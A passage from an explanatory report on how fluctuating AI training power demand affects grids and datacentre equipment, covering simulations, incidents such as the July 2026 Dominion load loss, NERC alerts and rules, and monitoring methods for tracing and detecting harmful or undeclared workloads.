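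A second experiment was a hardware-in-the-loop test in which 20 real servers, together drawing at most about 9 kW, reproduced the power pattern of training. The researchers multiplied the measured power by more than 100,000, to an average of 1 GW, and fed it into a model of the Saudi transmission grid that they had built from public information. The simulated site's power swung between about 0.7 and 1.4 GW. The root-mean-square frequency swing at one generator was 0.067 Hz, or about 0.19 Hz from lowest to highest if the swing was a sine wave, before the researchers' rescheduling method reduced it.

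The test shows that real servers can follow the pattern closely enough to drive the model, but it does not establish that a gigawatt of servers would behave the same way. Multiplying the measurement assumes that more than 100,000 copies of the small group are identical and perfectly in step.

### How other grid models compare

Three other studies examine large AI loads on simulated grids. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled several sites on simplified versions of the western and northeastern North American grids. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* looks for the largest swing that a grid can withstand. Al Kez and Foley studied sudden changes in demand. They discuss the results in an interview in *A Closer Look* (Foley and Al Kez, 2026).

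| Study | Simulated grid | AI load | Smoothing in the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexakis and colleagues | 68 nodes, 16 generators | One 420 MW site running one job | Power supplies and UPS | Controls reach their limits; swing grows but stays bounded |
| Ko and Zhu | 179 nodes, 60.8 GW | Seven 1 GW sites | None | Frequency swings by about 0.2 Hz |
| Ko and Zhu | 140 nodes, 27.7 GW | Three 1 GW sites | None | Frequency swings by about 0.1 Hz |
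| *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* | 4 nodes, weak connection | One site averaging 150 MW | None; UPS bypassed | Voltage collapses once the swing is large enough |
| Foley and Al Kez | Modified New England grid with little inertia | Fast ramps | Storage in some scenarios | Voltage dips, rapid frequency changes and instability |

The studies that simulate repeated swings agree that the effect depends heavily on how closely the load's rhythm matches a natural swing of the grid. In each of Ko and Zhu's two grid models, AI sites made up about 11% of the load, and their power mostly varied about once a second. Only the western model had a poorly damped natural swing near that rate, which helps explain why frequency moved half as far in the northeastern model.

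The same study shows that low inertia alone is not enough to predict large frequency swings. When Ko and Zhu halved the inertia of the western model's generators, the largest swing rose from about 0.2 to more than 0.4 Hz. When they instead replaced seven generators with renewable sources, inertia fell even further, but the swing was smaller than in the original grid, because the replacement had removed the natural swing that matched the load.

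### Test grids that were already unstable

Ko and Zhu's figures of 0.1 and 0.2 Hz need caution, because both of their test grids had natural swings with negative damping before the datacentres' power draw started to fluctuate. A real grid could not operate for long in that state.

The datacentres contributed to the swings. At around one cycle per second, the match between their demand and the grid's frequency was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was weak at slower rates, and Ko and Zhu attribute those slower swings to the grid's instability amplifying small variations. Repeating the study on a stable version of the same grid would show how much of the 0.2 Hz the datacentres can cause by themselves.

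Ko and Zhu's other assumptions were milder than those of Alexakis and colleagues. Only 20% of each site's capacity was fluctuating AI load. The main job took 90% of that load and drew 30% less power in its low phase, so at a 1 GW site its power would drop by about 54 MW, or roughly 5% of the site's capacity. Ko and Zhu left out the site's power electronics, but this should make little difference because slow swings pass through power supplies and UPSs. Leaving out storage would matter at a site that uses its batteries to smooth demand.

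The comparison of site sizes is less clear. Three large sites caused bigger swings than seven smaller ones with the same stated total demand of 7 GW, as expected from adding swings with different phases. But the text says each large site draws about 3.3 GW, while a table says 2.3 GW, and only the table's figure gives a total of about 7 GW. If the simulation used 3.3 GW, the total was about 10 GW, and the extra load could explain part of the difference.

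### When a swing ends in voltage collapse

*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* reports a worse outcome than the bounded swing that Alexakis and colleagues found. The weakest grid it modelled stayed stable when the demand of a site averaging 150 MW swung by 70 MW above and below that average. When the swing was 80 MW each way, the voltage oscillation grew until the voltage collapsed.

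The load was driving a natural swing with a damping ratio of 24.5%, which would count as very safe in an ordinary stability study. By the 1/(2ζ) rule, resonance at that damping only about doubles the movement. The failure occurred because a weak connection can deliver only limited power. The modelled servers were a constant-power load, so each dip in voltage led to a further fall, until the connection could not supply the power they needed at any voltage.

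Both results can be right, because the grids differ. The small grid had one local generator and a deliberately weak link to the outside. With a link two or three times as strong, the same swing settled at a constant size. A large site on a weak connection may therefore face voltage collapse from a swing that a stronger grid would tolerate.

The risk also depended on how closely the rhythm of the power swings matched the grid's. In a version of the weak grid with much less damping, the site lost stability at a swing of about 41 MW above and below its average when the rhythms matched. The grid tolerated swings of 75 MW when the site's rhythm was 10% slower and 136 MW when it was 10% faster. Real training steps vary in length, and Ko and Zhu assume a typical variation of 10%, so a simulation with a perfectly steady rhythm probably overstates the danger from many real jobs. However, Alexakis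 and colleagues measured nearly identical cycles, which shows that some jobs can be very steady, at least on a single GPU.

### Several sites on one grid

Power swings at separate datacentres can also add up or cancel out, depending on their timing. In a larger grid modelled in the *Forced Oscillations* preprint, a second site in the same area nearly doubled the voltage swing when it was in step with the first. When it ran half a cycle behind, the swing fell to about 3% of what one site caused.

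Distance complicates this, because the grid delays and reshapes each site's effect. When two sites in different areas swung in step, their effects partly cancelled at one location in one test and reinforced each other in another test. Spreading out the seven sites in Ko and Zhu's study made the oscillations larger, contrary to their expectation, because the sites then drove more of the grid's natural swings. A planner would have to study the particular grid to know whether spreading sites out or grouping them together is safer.

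In *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, Ko and Zhu (2026) tested how much alignment matters by modelling four fluctuating loads of 300 MW each on a grid of about 6 GW. They first calculated the worst case, in which every load has the same rhythm and the timing that adds most to the swing. They then ran 2,000 simulations in which each load's rhythm and timing were random. Most of these produced small frequency swings, even though the loads together were very large for the grid.

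Abrupt steps in power demand also caused larger swings than gradual changes, because a square wave contains faster components that can match other natural frequencies of the grid. A model that represents training as a smooth wave can therefore understate the swings, while one that uses perfect steps may overstate them. The worst case from either type of model is useful for setting a limit, but it doesn't reliably predict ordinary operation.

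### Fast ramps in grids with little spinning mass

A single large change in demand can disturb a grid. Al Kez and Foley simulated fast ramps in demand from AI training on a modified New England grid where inverter-based sources supplied much of the power. They found the ramps could cause voltage dips, rapid changes in frequency and instability, even without a generator fault.

Inertia has a more direct effect here than on a repeated swing because, in the formula for the rate of change of frequency, halving H doubles the initial rate for the same step in demand, whatever the grid's natural rhythms. Mughees and colleagues simulated a drop in demand, in which a 2 GW site switched to its batteries and stopped drawing most of its power from the grid. With 30 GW of generators and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency rose at 0.46 Hz per second, close to the 0.49 that the formula gives.

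The size and speed of the ramp are therefore the main assumptions. A facility shared by many tenants is unlikely to produce a step of gigawatts unless a common event, such as a voltage dip, makes its equipment disconnect at once. A single training job that fills a large site could produce a step of hundreds of megawatts when it starts, stops or crashes.

Foley and Al Kez say that their results indicate how sensitive a grid could be and are not precise predictions. They had little detailed data from working datacentres, and how a real site ramps depends on its design, workloads and controls. They also found that batteries helped more when sites acted together than when each site used its own in isolation. Synchrony makes forced oscillations worse, but here it made the batteries more effective because they all opposed the same change in frequency.

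## What has happened in working datacentres

Rapid changes in AI power demand already seem to be damaging equipment during normal operation. Operators publish few measurements, so the evidence comes from industry interviews, recordings from the public grid and reviews of incidents in which many datacentres disconnected from the grid at once.

### Batteries, engines and turbines that failed early

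*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists in the US and Europe. Almost all of them said the physical stress on AI facilities was evident. The article gives four main cases.

| Equipment | Reported damage | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries that smooth power swings | Some needed replacing within months or weeks | Uptime Institute and others who work with operators |
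| Small gas engines that power datacentres | Broken cranks | Several unnamed people |
| Gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | Cracks | One unnamed person |
| Turbines at much smaller UK datacentres | Cracks | Andrew Cunningham, head of GeoPura |

The battery cases have the best support, because the Uptime Institute advises the industry on reliability and sees many sites. The Colossus case depends on one person's account, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, did not respond to Bloomberg. GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power flows, so Cunningham has a commercial interest in the problem, as do several of the other people Malik names. The article lists cooling systems among the equipment that wears out early but gives no example.

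Simple arithmetic makes the battery failures believable. A battery that supplies 1 MW every other second, and recharges in between, delivers 12 MWh a day. If it holds only enough energy for five minutes at 1 MW, that equals 144 full discharges a day, so it would reach a plausible rated life of 5,000 full discharges in five weeks. A battery with an hour's supply would take about 14 months. Real batteries might last longer, because shallow discharges usually wear a lithium battery less than deep ones that deliver the same energy.

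Swings in a datacentre's demand strain on-site generators more than generators on a large grid. If a site relies entirely on its own 500 MW of turbines, a 100 MW swing is 20% of their capacity. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern US, was supplying about 100 GW on one morning in July 2026, so the same swing would have been about 0.1% of its supply.

A large turbine-generator has several heavy rotors joined by shafts, which twist slightly as they transmit power. A sudden change in demand briefly makes the rotors turn at different speeds, which twists the shafts back and forth. Skybrian's excerpt of an Investor's Business Daily article, *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*, quotes Chaudhuri, who co-authored a study of this effect at Pennsylvania State University. Chaudhuri had heard of several generator shafts snapping because of such fluctuations,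 including one on a machine of at least 50 MW. This would be the permanent damage that Choukse and colleagues warned about, but the account is second-hand and gives no site or date. Tesla, which sells batteries that smooth out swings in power demand, helped to fund the study.

Drew Baglino, whose company Heron Power makes equipment for managing power fluctuations, told Malik that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW for a split second. If Baglino is right, the overshoot that Alexakis and colleagues measured on a single GPU also occurs in large data halls. A published recording of power draw at one such site would show whether it does.

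Equipment problems can also keep a site offline for much of the time. A person involved in financing datacentres told Malik that some were running closer to 80% of the time than the expected 100%. Carrier Management (2026), in a later version of the article, reports that the developer of a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas allowed extra time for engineering, which delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

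These accounts make it likely that AI power swings shorten the life of some batteries and generators, but they do not show by how much. An engine might also break because it was poorly maintained or run harder than its maker intended. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the power records from before each failure and the number of similar machines that survived. None of the cases involves one customer's job damaging equipment that other customers relied on.

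### The 14.7 Hz oscillation on Dominion's grid

In 2025, Mishra and colleagues traced an oscillation of 14.7 cycles per second on the grid of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, to a datacentre. This is better evidence than an interview because it links a disturbance outside the building to a particular facility.

The 14.7 Hz oscillation is much faster than the training steps in the grid simulations and much slower than the swings in the Bit2Watt attack. UPS controls are one possible source. In the models Maharjan and colleagues tested, negative resistance appeared only below about 190 Hz, which is consistent with an oscillation at this frequency.

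If a building's own controls produce an oscillation, the tenants may not affect it at all, or may affect it only by changing the load on the UPS. Comparing job records with grid readings from the same minutes would help distinguish these cases.

Engineers watch this range because large turbine shafts have natural twisting frequencies of roughly 10 to 50 Hz. Sreemant Roy, a power-quality specialist at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, told Malik that oscillations slower than the mains frequency can damage equipment elsewhere on the network.

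### Why datacentres leave the grid together

The largest disturbances so far came from datacentres that suddenly stopped drawing power because their ride-through (the ability to stay connected during a brief grid disturbance) was poor.

When a power line short-circuits, the voltage drops across the surrounding area until relays disconnect the line, usually within a few hundredths of a second. A UPS switches the servers to batteries if the voltage moves outside a set range, and diesel generators take over if the problem continues. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, explains that operators chose sensitive settings because switching to a battery costs them almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive.

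Such a switch works as intended inside the building, where computing continues, but it suddenly removes demand from the grid. Many facilities switch together because the same voltage dip reaches all of them and because the industry reuses similar designs across campuses.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, a standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1.5 GW of datacentre load, all of it disconnected by the customers' own equipment.

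Most of that load, about 1.26 GW, stayed connected through two dips and disconnected on the third. According to Savalia, NERC attributed this to devices that count voltage disturbances. They typically switch a facility to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The load therefore stayed off the grid for hours, although each dip was very short.

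Planners' assumptions leave out this behaviour. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners who lack reliable settings to assume that a datacentre disconnects when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. Under that assumption, everything would have disconnected on the first dip at the voltages recorded in 2024. NERC illustrates its modelling advice with a relay that trips after 30 seconds below 85%, which would not have tripped. A planner would have needed to know about the counters to predict the real event.

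### The loss of 3.8 GW in July 2026

A similar event occurred on 22 July 2026, with more than twice the load. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. At 07:56, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled free from its metal sleeve. Dominion thinks the sleeve had overheated because someone had not tightened its bolts properly. Relays cleared the fault as designed, within two to three mains cycles (at most 50 milliseconds).

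Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times over the next 80 seconds. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of load 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 MW about a minute later. Its total demand fell by 22%, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. The drop equals about 60% of the combined maximum demand of the two datacentre clusters where the load was lost.

The original fault and several failed reconnections had already disturbed the voltage before the first loss. Counters like those of 2024 would fit this timing, but PJM says only that ride-through performance was the likely cause. PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage. Voltage rises after a large load disconnects because the power lines carry less current. Some of the remaining datacentres then disconnected too.

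The two companies' figures leave some doubt about that sequence. PJM's readings show a drop of 3,779 MW by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's timeline. Dominion's two losses also add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total either company gives. The final review may therefore change the explanation of the second loss.

The grid's frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz, PJM rebalanced generation within nine minutes, and customers returned their load within half an hour. If the effect scales with the size of the loss, suddenly losing 100 MW on the same grid would change the frequency by about 0.002 Hz. The local voltage would respond more strongly, and repeated swings could still build up.

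PJM had seen losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and February 2025, so the 2026 event was its largest. It also counts against a claim made two months earlier by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*).

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the datacentres disconnected too early in response to a fault that the grid had cleared normally. Savalia agrees that the settings need to change but points out that staying connected during a fault lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Some existing facilities can't stay connected unless they are redesigned. Operators therefore have to balance the safety of the shared servers against the stability of the grid.

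### How hard it would be to prove an attack

None of these accounts describes a deliberate attack. Malik's sources blame ordinary AI training, and Dominion blames a badly fitted connection.

A deliberate attack could, however, look like an accident. An investigator would first have to show that one tenant's job caused the damage, and several companies may hold parts of the evidence. The utility has the voltage recordings, the building's owner has the power meters, and the cloud provider has the job records. In colocation, the tenant may be the only one who knows what its servers were doing. A failure that follows months of wear is even harder to trace, because many customers may have used the equipment in that time.

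The investigator would then have to show that the tenant meant to cause harm. Showing that the job and the disturbance had the same rhythm would not be enough, since legitimate training can produce the same pattern. A job that did no useful work would be more suspicious, but some operators run calculations whose results they discard, to keep their power draw steady. False identities, repeated runs after a warning, or messages describing the plan would be better evidence.

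Field evidence confirms some of the physical routes by which workloads could cause damage. Computing can strain batteries and generators, and datacentres can change a region's voltage and frequency within seconds. Laboratory tests on a few servers could not establish either effect at full scale.

These events do not show that one tenant could cause such effects at will. A broken line started the July 2026 event, and the facilities' own protection caused the effects that followed. A tenant could set off the same protection only if its workload caused a deep enough voltage dip. The supercomputer test changed the voltage by less than 0.1%, whereas the ERCOT and NERC examples involve dips of at least 25% and 15% respectively. The test used only a few nodes, so a large tenant on a weak connection could have much more effect, but it would have to cause a far larger dip than the test did.

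### What NERC found and asked for

NERC had noticed sudden losses of computing load in both the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022. NERC (2026) wrote in a draft of its 2026 alert that planning studies had not predicted these losses. The coalition told Marshall that it knew of no such event caused by datacentres in Texas. Both statements could be true, because NERC's category of computing loads also includes cryptocurrency mines.

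In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies a Level 2 alert, the middle of its three levels, and asked how they handled large loads. According to Utility Dive, NERC concluded that the companies generally lacked adequate processes for computing loads. *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*, from the regional reliability body MRO, adds that companies recorded little about how these loads behaved during disturbances. Malik reports that NERC also examined working datacentres totalling more than 33 GW and found that about three quarters of their models did not adequately show rapid changes.

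These gaps make the simulations in the previous section harder to check, because planners need a recording of a real datacentre during a disturbance to tell whether a modelled one behaves realistically.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, on computing loads. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for the companies that plan and run the grid:

1. Collect detailed data from each site, including its UPS settings, its protection, how fast its demand can change and what kind of computing it does.
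2. Study how much computing load an area can take before its voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and plan for many sites disconnecting at once.
3. Review the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible by moving the voltage 10% up and down with the computers running.
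5. Make sure that ordinary, correctly cleared faults do not cut off computing load, and work with customers on ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication with sites, so that grid operators can give them instructions in an emergency.

The alert doesn't require companies to take these actions, and NERC can't penalise a company that ignores them. But companies already registered with NERC had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

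Some descriptions make the alert sound stricter than it is. Malik writes that it required big datacentres to address the risks, but NERC issued it to grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the seven actions, which contradicts the alert.

NERC does not appear to have published a summary of the August replies, so it is unclear how many companies have acted. Its rules require an anonymised report to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid.

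None of the seven actions mentions hostile tenants. Several would still help, because better ride-through limits the damage from a disturbance whatever its cause. The recorders could show when a site's power began to oscillate, but a recorder at the grid connection measures the whole site, so an investigator would also need the operator's records to find the tenant responsible. NERC also asks for the site's fastest change in demand in megawatts per minute. An operator that calculated this from one-minute averages would miss a swing that repeats every second.

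### Proposed rules for large computing loads

NERC is also writing rules that would apply to the datacentres themselves. Its first draft, in April 2026, covered sites with at least 20 MW of load connected at 60 kV or more, if at least 1 MW of that load was computing. By August, it had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. The change leaves out smaller colocation sites, where a single customer can occupy a larger share of the building.

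On 16 July, six days before the large loss in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed rules kept the 50 MW threshold and still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

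The first set mainly covers connection requirements and the data planners need. It does not set a minimum standard for ride-through, but PJM expects one in 2027. Texas's ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026.

Under the August draft, NERC would register the owners and operators of computing sites. A cloud customer is neither, and a colocation tenant usually owns its servers but not the site. If NERC keeps these definitions, its rules will apply to the company that runs the building, which would then have to control its tenants through contracts and its own technical limits.

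## Tests of what monitoring sees and misses

An operator can limit a harmful job only after noticing it, and ordinary monitoring can miss harmful jobs for three reasons. Security software looks for break-ins, but a power attack doesn't involve one. Power readings are usually averages, which can hide fast swings. Jobs that look normal individually can also add up to an abnormal total.

### Normal jobs with an abnormal total

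When there is no break-in to find, examining the job itself may not help either. In the earlier example of 100 training jobs that each swing by 1 MW, the total swing is about ten times as large when the jobs are in step as when their timing is random. The 100 power records are otherwise the same in both cases, so an operator checking them one by one would see nothing wrong. To notice the difference, the operator has to add the records together or measure the whole site.

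### How averages hide a swing

Suppose a GPU repeatedly draws 600 W for a quarter of a second, then 200 W for a quarter of a second. If a meter reports one-second averages, each average covers exactly two cycles, so the meter shows a constant 400 W, just as it would for a GPU drawing a steady 400 W. Most swings don't fit a whole number of cycles into the averaging period, so they appear in the record, but smaller than they are. With a cycle of 0.8 seconds, the averages would vary between 360 and 440 W, so a swing of 400 W would look like one of 80 W.

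Averaged readings are adequate for many purposes. Breakers respond to heat that builds up over seconds or minutes, and electricity bills depend on total energy. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found that readings 30 seconds apart were accurate enough to measure a GPU's efficiency over 50 minutes. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, DCGM, can collect readings ten times a second, but an operator who only wants to measure efficiency has little reason to collect them that often.

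The GPU's own sensors also leave gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements*. On the A100 and H100, the standard reading covered only 25% of the running time. In one test on an A100, the reported power for the same short calculation ranged from 80 to 200 W. NVIDIA added an "instantaneous" reading in 2023, but it updates only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the older reading is still a one-second average.

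McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, found similar problems on the Frontier supercomputer. They made its AMD GPUs alternate between one second of full load and one second of idling. The averaged power reading never showed the full swing because it needed a few seconds to catch up with each change in load.

The same GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, updated every millisecond. Dividing the increase since the last reading by the elapsed time gives the power without the built-in averaging. McDaniel and colleagues used this method to follow swings that repeated as often as about every 4 milliseconds. Separate sensors in each server updated every 100 milliseconds and often missed shorter changes.

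A meter that takes readings too rarely can also show a false rhythm, an effect called aliasing. If a swing repeats 1.1 times a second and the meter takes a snapshot once a second, each snapshot catches the swing a tenth of a cycle further on. The record then shows a slow swing that repeats every ten seconds, so the operator may look for the wrong job. To follow a swing correctly, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle.

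Reading a sensor more often than it updates provides no new information. Ji and colleagues list 450 readings a second for NVIDIA's monitoring interface. If the sensor updates ten times a second, about 44 of every 45 readings repeat the last value.

Operators could detect the slow power swings that matter most to the grid much better with the sensors they have. Ten readings a second from each of the 83,000 GPUs at Meta's site, at four bytes per reading, would come to about 290 GB a day before compression. Keeping only the highest and lowest reading from each minute would take far less space and still distinguish the swinging GPU in the example from the steady one.

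### The Bit2Watt detection test

Ji and colleagues tested how well four kinds of monitoring could detect their attack:

- power readings alone
- power readings with other routine GPU data, such as utilisation and temperature
- the same data with detailed counters from CUPTI, NVIDIA's tool for analysing how programs run
- dedicated sensors that picked up electromagnetic emissions from the power line and the voltage regulators beside the chip

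Routine telemetry detected the attacks only to a limited extent, while the dedicated sensors did much better. With the same type of detector, the attack hidden in model training was consistently harder to find than the one run by a purpose-built program.

The detector was weak. Ji and colleagues knew of no established detector for this kind of attack, so they used logistic regression, which multiplies each reading by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. In its basic form, it can't learn that two readings are suspicious only in combination. A better detector might detect attacks more accurately from the same telemetry, but it couldn't recover a swing that averaging had already removed.

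Routine telemetry can be enough for simpler tasks, such as identifying the type of workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites a study in which once-a-second GPU readings reliably identified language-model training when nobody tried to hide it. When the training was disguised in one particular way, the detection rate fell to about 43%.

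The advantage of dedicated sensors also needs a field trial, because Ji and colleagues ran all their experiments in controlled settings. In a working datacentre, the sensors would pick up electrical noise from many other machines, and thousands of legitimate jobs could set off false alarms. Placing a sensor near every server's voltage regulators would also cost much more than reading data the servers already produce.

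The attack's signal faded between the GPU and the rack, partly because the rack meter took only one reading a second. The servers' power supplies had also absorbed most of the fast variation, so much of what was missing from the rack readings never reached the meter. A sensor further upstream would have a better chance of detecting the UPS distortion in the Bit2Watt testbed, because that distortion was slower and reached the grid side of the equipment.

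### Meters at the grid connection

A meter where the site joins the grid measures the site's total power draw, so it can reveal a combined swing even if every job looks normal. Utilities often use phasor measurement units, which typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) found these meters highly effective for slow swings between generators but limited for faster ones, partly because the meters filter the signal. Recording the full waveform reveals more but produces much more data.

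Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* that the filtering is a smaller problem than it seems. The filter shrinks a fast oscillation and the background noise at the same frequency equally, so the oscillation still stands out.

In one simulated case, a detector that searched a wide range of frequencies together caught an oscillation less than 20% of the time, while one that examined each frequency separately caught it almost every time. The filter removed a few frequencies completely and made the other fast oscillations look smaller than they were. Existing meters may therefore be good enough to detect a fast oscillation but not to measure its size.

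A modest power meter may be enough to recognise a large training job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of whole facilities. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of the eight disguises they tested hid training from up to 73% of five-minute checks, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In a public cloud, however, most of the training it found would be permitted.

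A meter outside the building can't always show why power changed. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) compares two events. In one, a fifth of a site's equipment switches to backup power. In the other, all the equipment stays connected but computing demand falls by a fifth. In the paper's simplest model, voltage and current at the grid connection are identical in both cases.

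Protective equipment can disconnect a load faster than a change in computing passes through the power supplies, so the first moments of the two events can look different. If the fault recorders that NERC has asked for miss that difference, investigators also need workload data from inside the site to identify the cause.

### Tracing a swing to particular jobs

Once an operator sees the total swinging, it has to find the jobs responsible. Alexakis and colleagues propose a method based on signal energy, which measures the size of a swing and has nothing to do with the electricity bill. To calculate it, they take a job's difference from its own average power at each moment, square it and add up the results over time. A job's contribution is then

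own signal energy + 2 × overlap with all other jobs

The overlap is the job's difference from its average power multiplied by the other jobs' combined difference from theirs, summed over the same period. It is positive when the job's power rises and falls with the others' and negative when it moves against them. The formula follows from (p + q)² − q² = p² + 2pq, where p is the job's difference and q is the other jobs' combined difference. The contribution is therefore how much the total's signal energy would change if this job drew constant power.

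Take two jobs, A and B, that each swing by 1 MW above and below their average. The other jobs at the site together swing by 4 MW. Job A moves in step with them and job B moves exactly against them, so the site's total swings by 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 MW. If power switches between a high and a low level, the calculation for each moment is:

| Job | Own energy | Everyone else's swing | Twice the overlap | Contribution |
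|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reinforcing | 1² = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 MW | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 7 |
| B, cancelling | 1² = 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 MW | 2 × (−1) × 5 = −10 | −9 |

Without A's swing, the total would swing by 3 MW instead of 4 MW, and the square of the swing would fall from 16 to 9. Without B's swing, the total would swing by 5 MW, and the square would rise to 25. A therefore makes the total swing larger and B makes it smaller, even though their power records differ only in timing.

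The method also addresses the problem of the 100 normal-looking jobs. Each job contributes 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 if they are all in step, but only about 1 on average if their timing is random.

The contributions are better for ranking jobs than for dividing up blame or costs. For the 100 jobs in step, they add up to 19,900, nearly twice the combined signal's energy of 10,000, because the overlap between any two jobs counts toward both. An honest job can also have a large contribution if it happens to run in step with a much larger job. Alexakis and colleagues say the method identifies the source of a swing and does not infer intent.

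The test used a simulated facility with an average demand of about 420 MW, in which 5,040 computing nodes ran training jobs. Three large jobs used 3,455 nodes, and all of them ranked above all 1,585 nodes running smaller background jobs. The calculation counted only the frequencies at which the site's total demand swung strongly. An operator could similarly limit it to the frequencies most dangerous for the local grid.

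This test was fairly easy. The nodes of each large job were perfectly synchronized, and the background jobs had many different rhythms, so few of the background jobs would have had much signal energy at the frequencies that mattered. A harder test would include small benign jobs with the same rhythm as the large ones.

Real readings also have timing errors. For a smooth swing that repeats once a second, a clock error of 0.1 seconds between two meters reduces the measured overlap by about 19%. An error of 0.25 seconds reduces it to zero, and an error of 0.5 seconds makes a job that reinforces the swing look like one that cancels it. One-second averages would be useless because they would remove the swing from every job's record.

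Alexakis and colleagues also used their detection scheme in the hardware-in-the-loop test with 20 servers, where it flagged the oscillation within the first cycle. But the simulated adversary controlled all 20 servers, so the test could not show whether the scheme would wrongly flag an honest tenant.

### Checking that a GPU does the declared work

Alexakis and colleagues suggest that operators should require customers to declare training in advance and should use power records to look for undeclared training. Kimpson (2026) tested a related check on real hardware in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The study is about enforcing agreements on AI development, so the untrusted party is the company that operates the GPU, but a cloud provider could use the same approach to check a tenant.

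Kimpson clamped a current probe to a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference, other computing and idle time. A separate probe is harder to tamper with than the GPU's own sensors because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator controls the software that reads those sensors. A tenant who rents a whole server may have similar control.

The check learned only from recordings of permitted work: idle time and the two stages of inference (reading a prompt and generating an answer). It scored each five-second window of current by how much it differed from those recordings. A new window began every second, and the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual.

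| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of hidden training | at least 99.9% flagged |
| Windows of permitted answer generation | 0.6% wrongly flagged |
| Windows of idle time | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
| 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes | all detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
| 8.8 hours of permitted work | one false alarm |

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour generating answers. The monitor raised no false alarms while the GPU was generating answers, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

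The experiment was also small, using one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The disguises were not adjusted in response to the detector. A provider serving many models would have to record references for every kind of permitted work. In a separate check, a detector using references recorded in a single session wrongly flagged an average of 29% of answer generation from other days.

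The check depends heavily on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which any operator would notice. But if the recordings include training, whether by accident or on purpose, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recording, spreading it over several sessions and regularly testing the monitor with known training.

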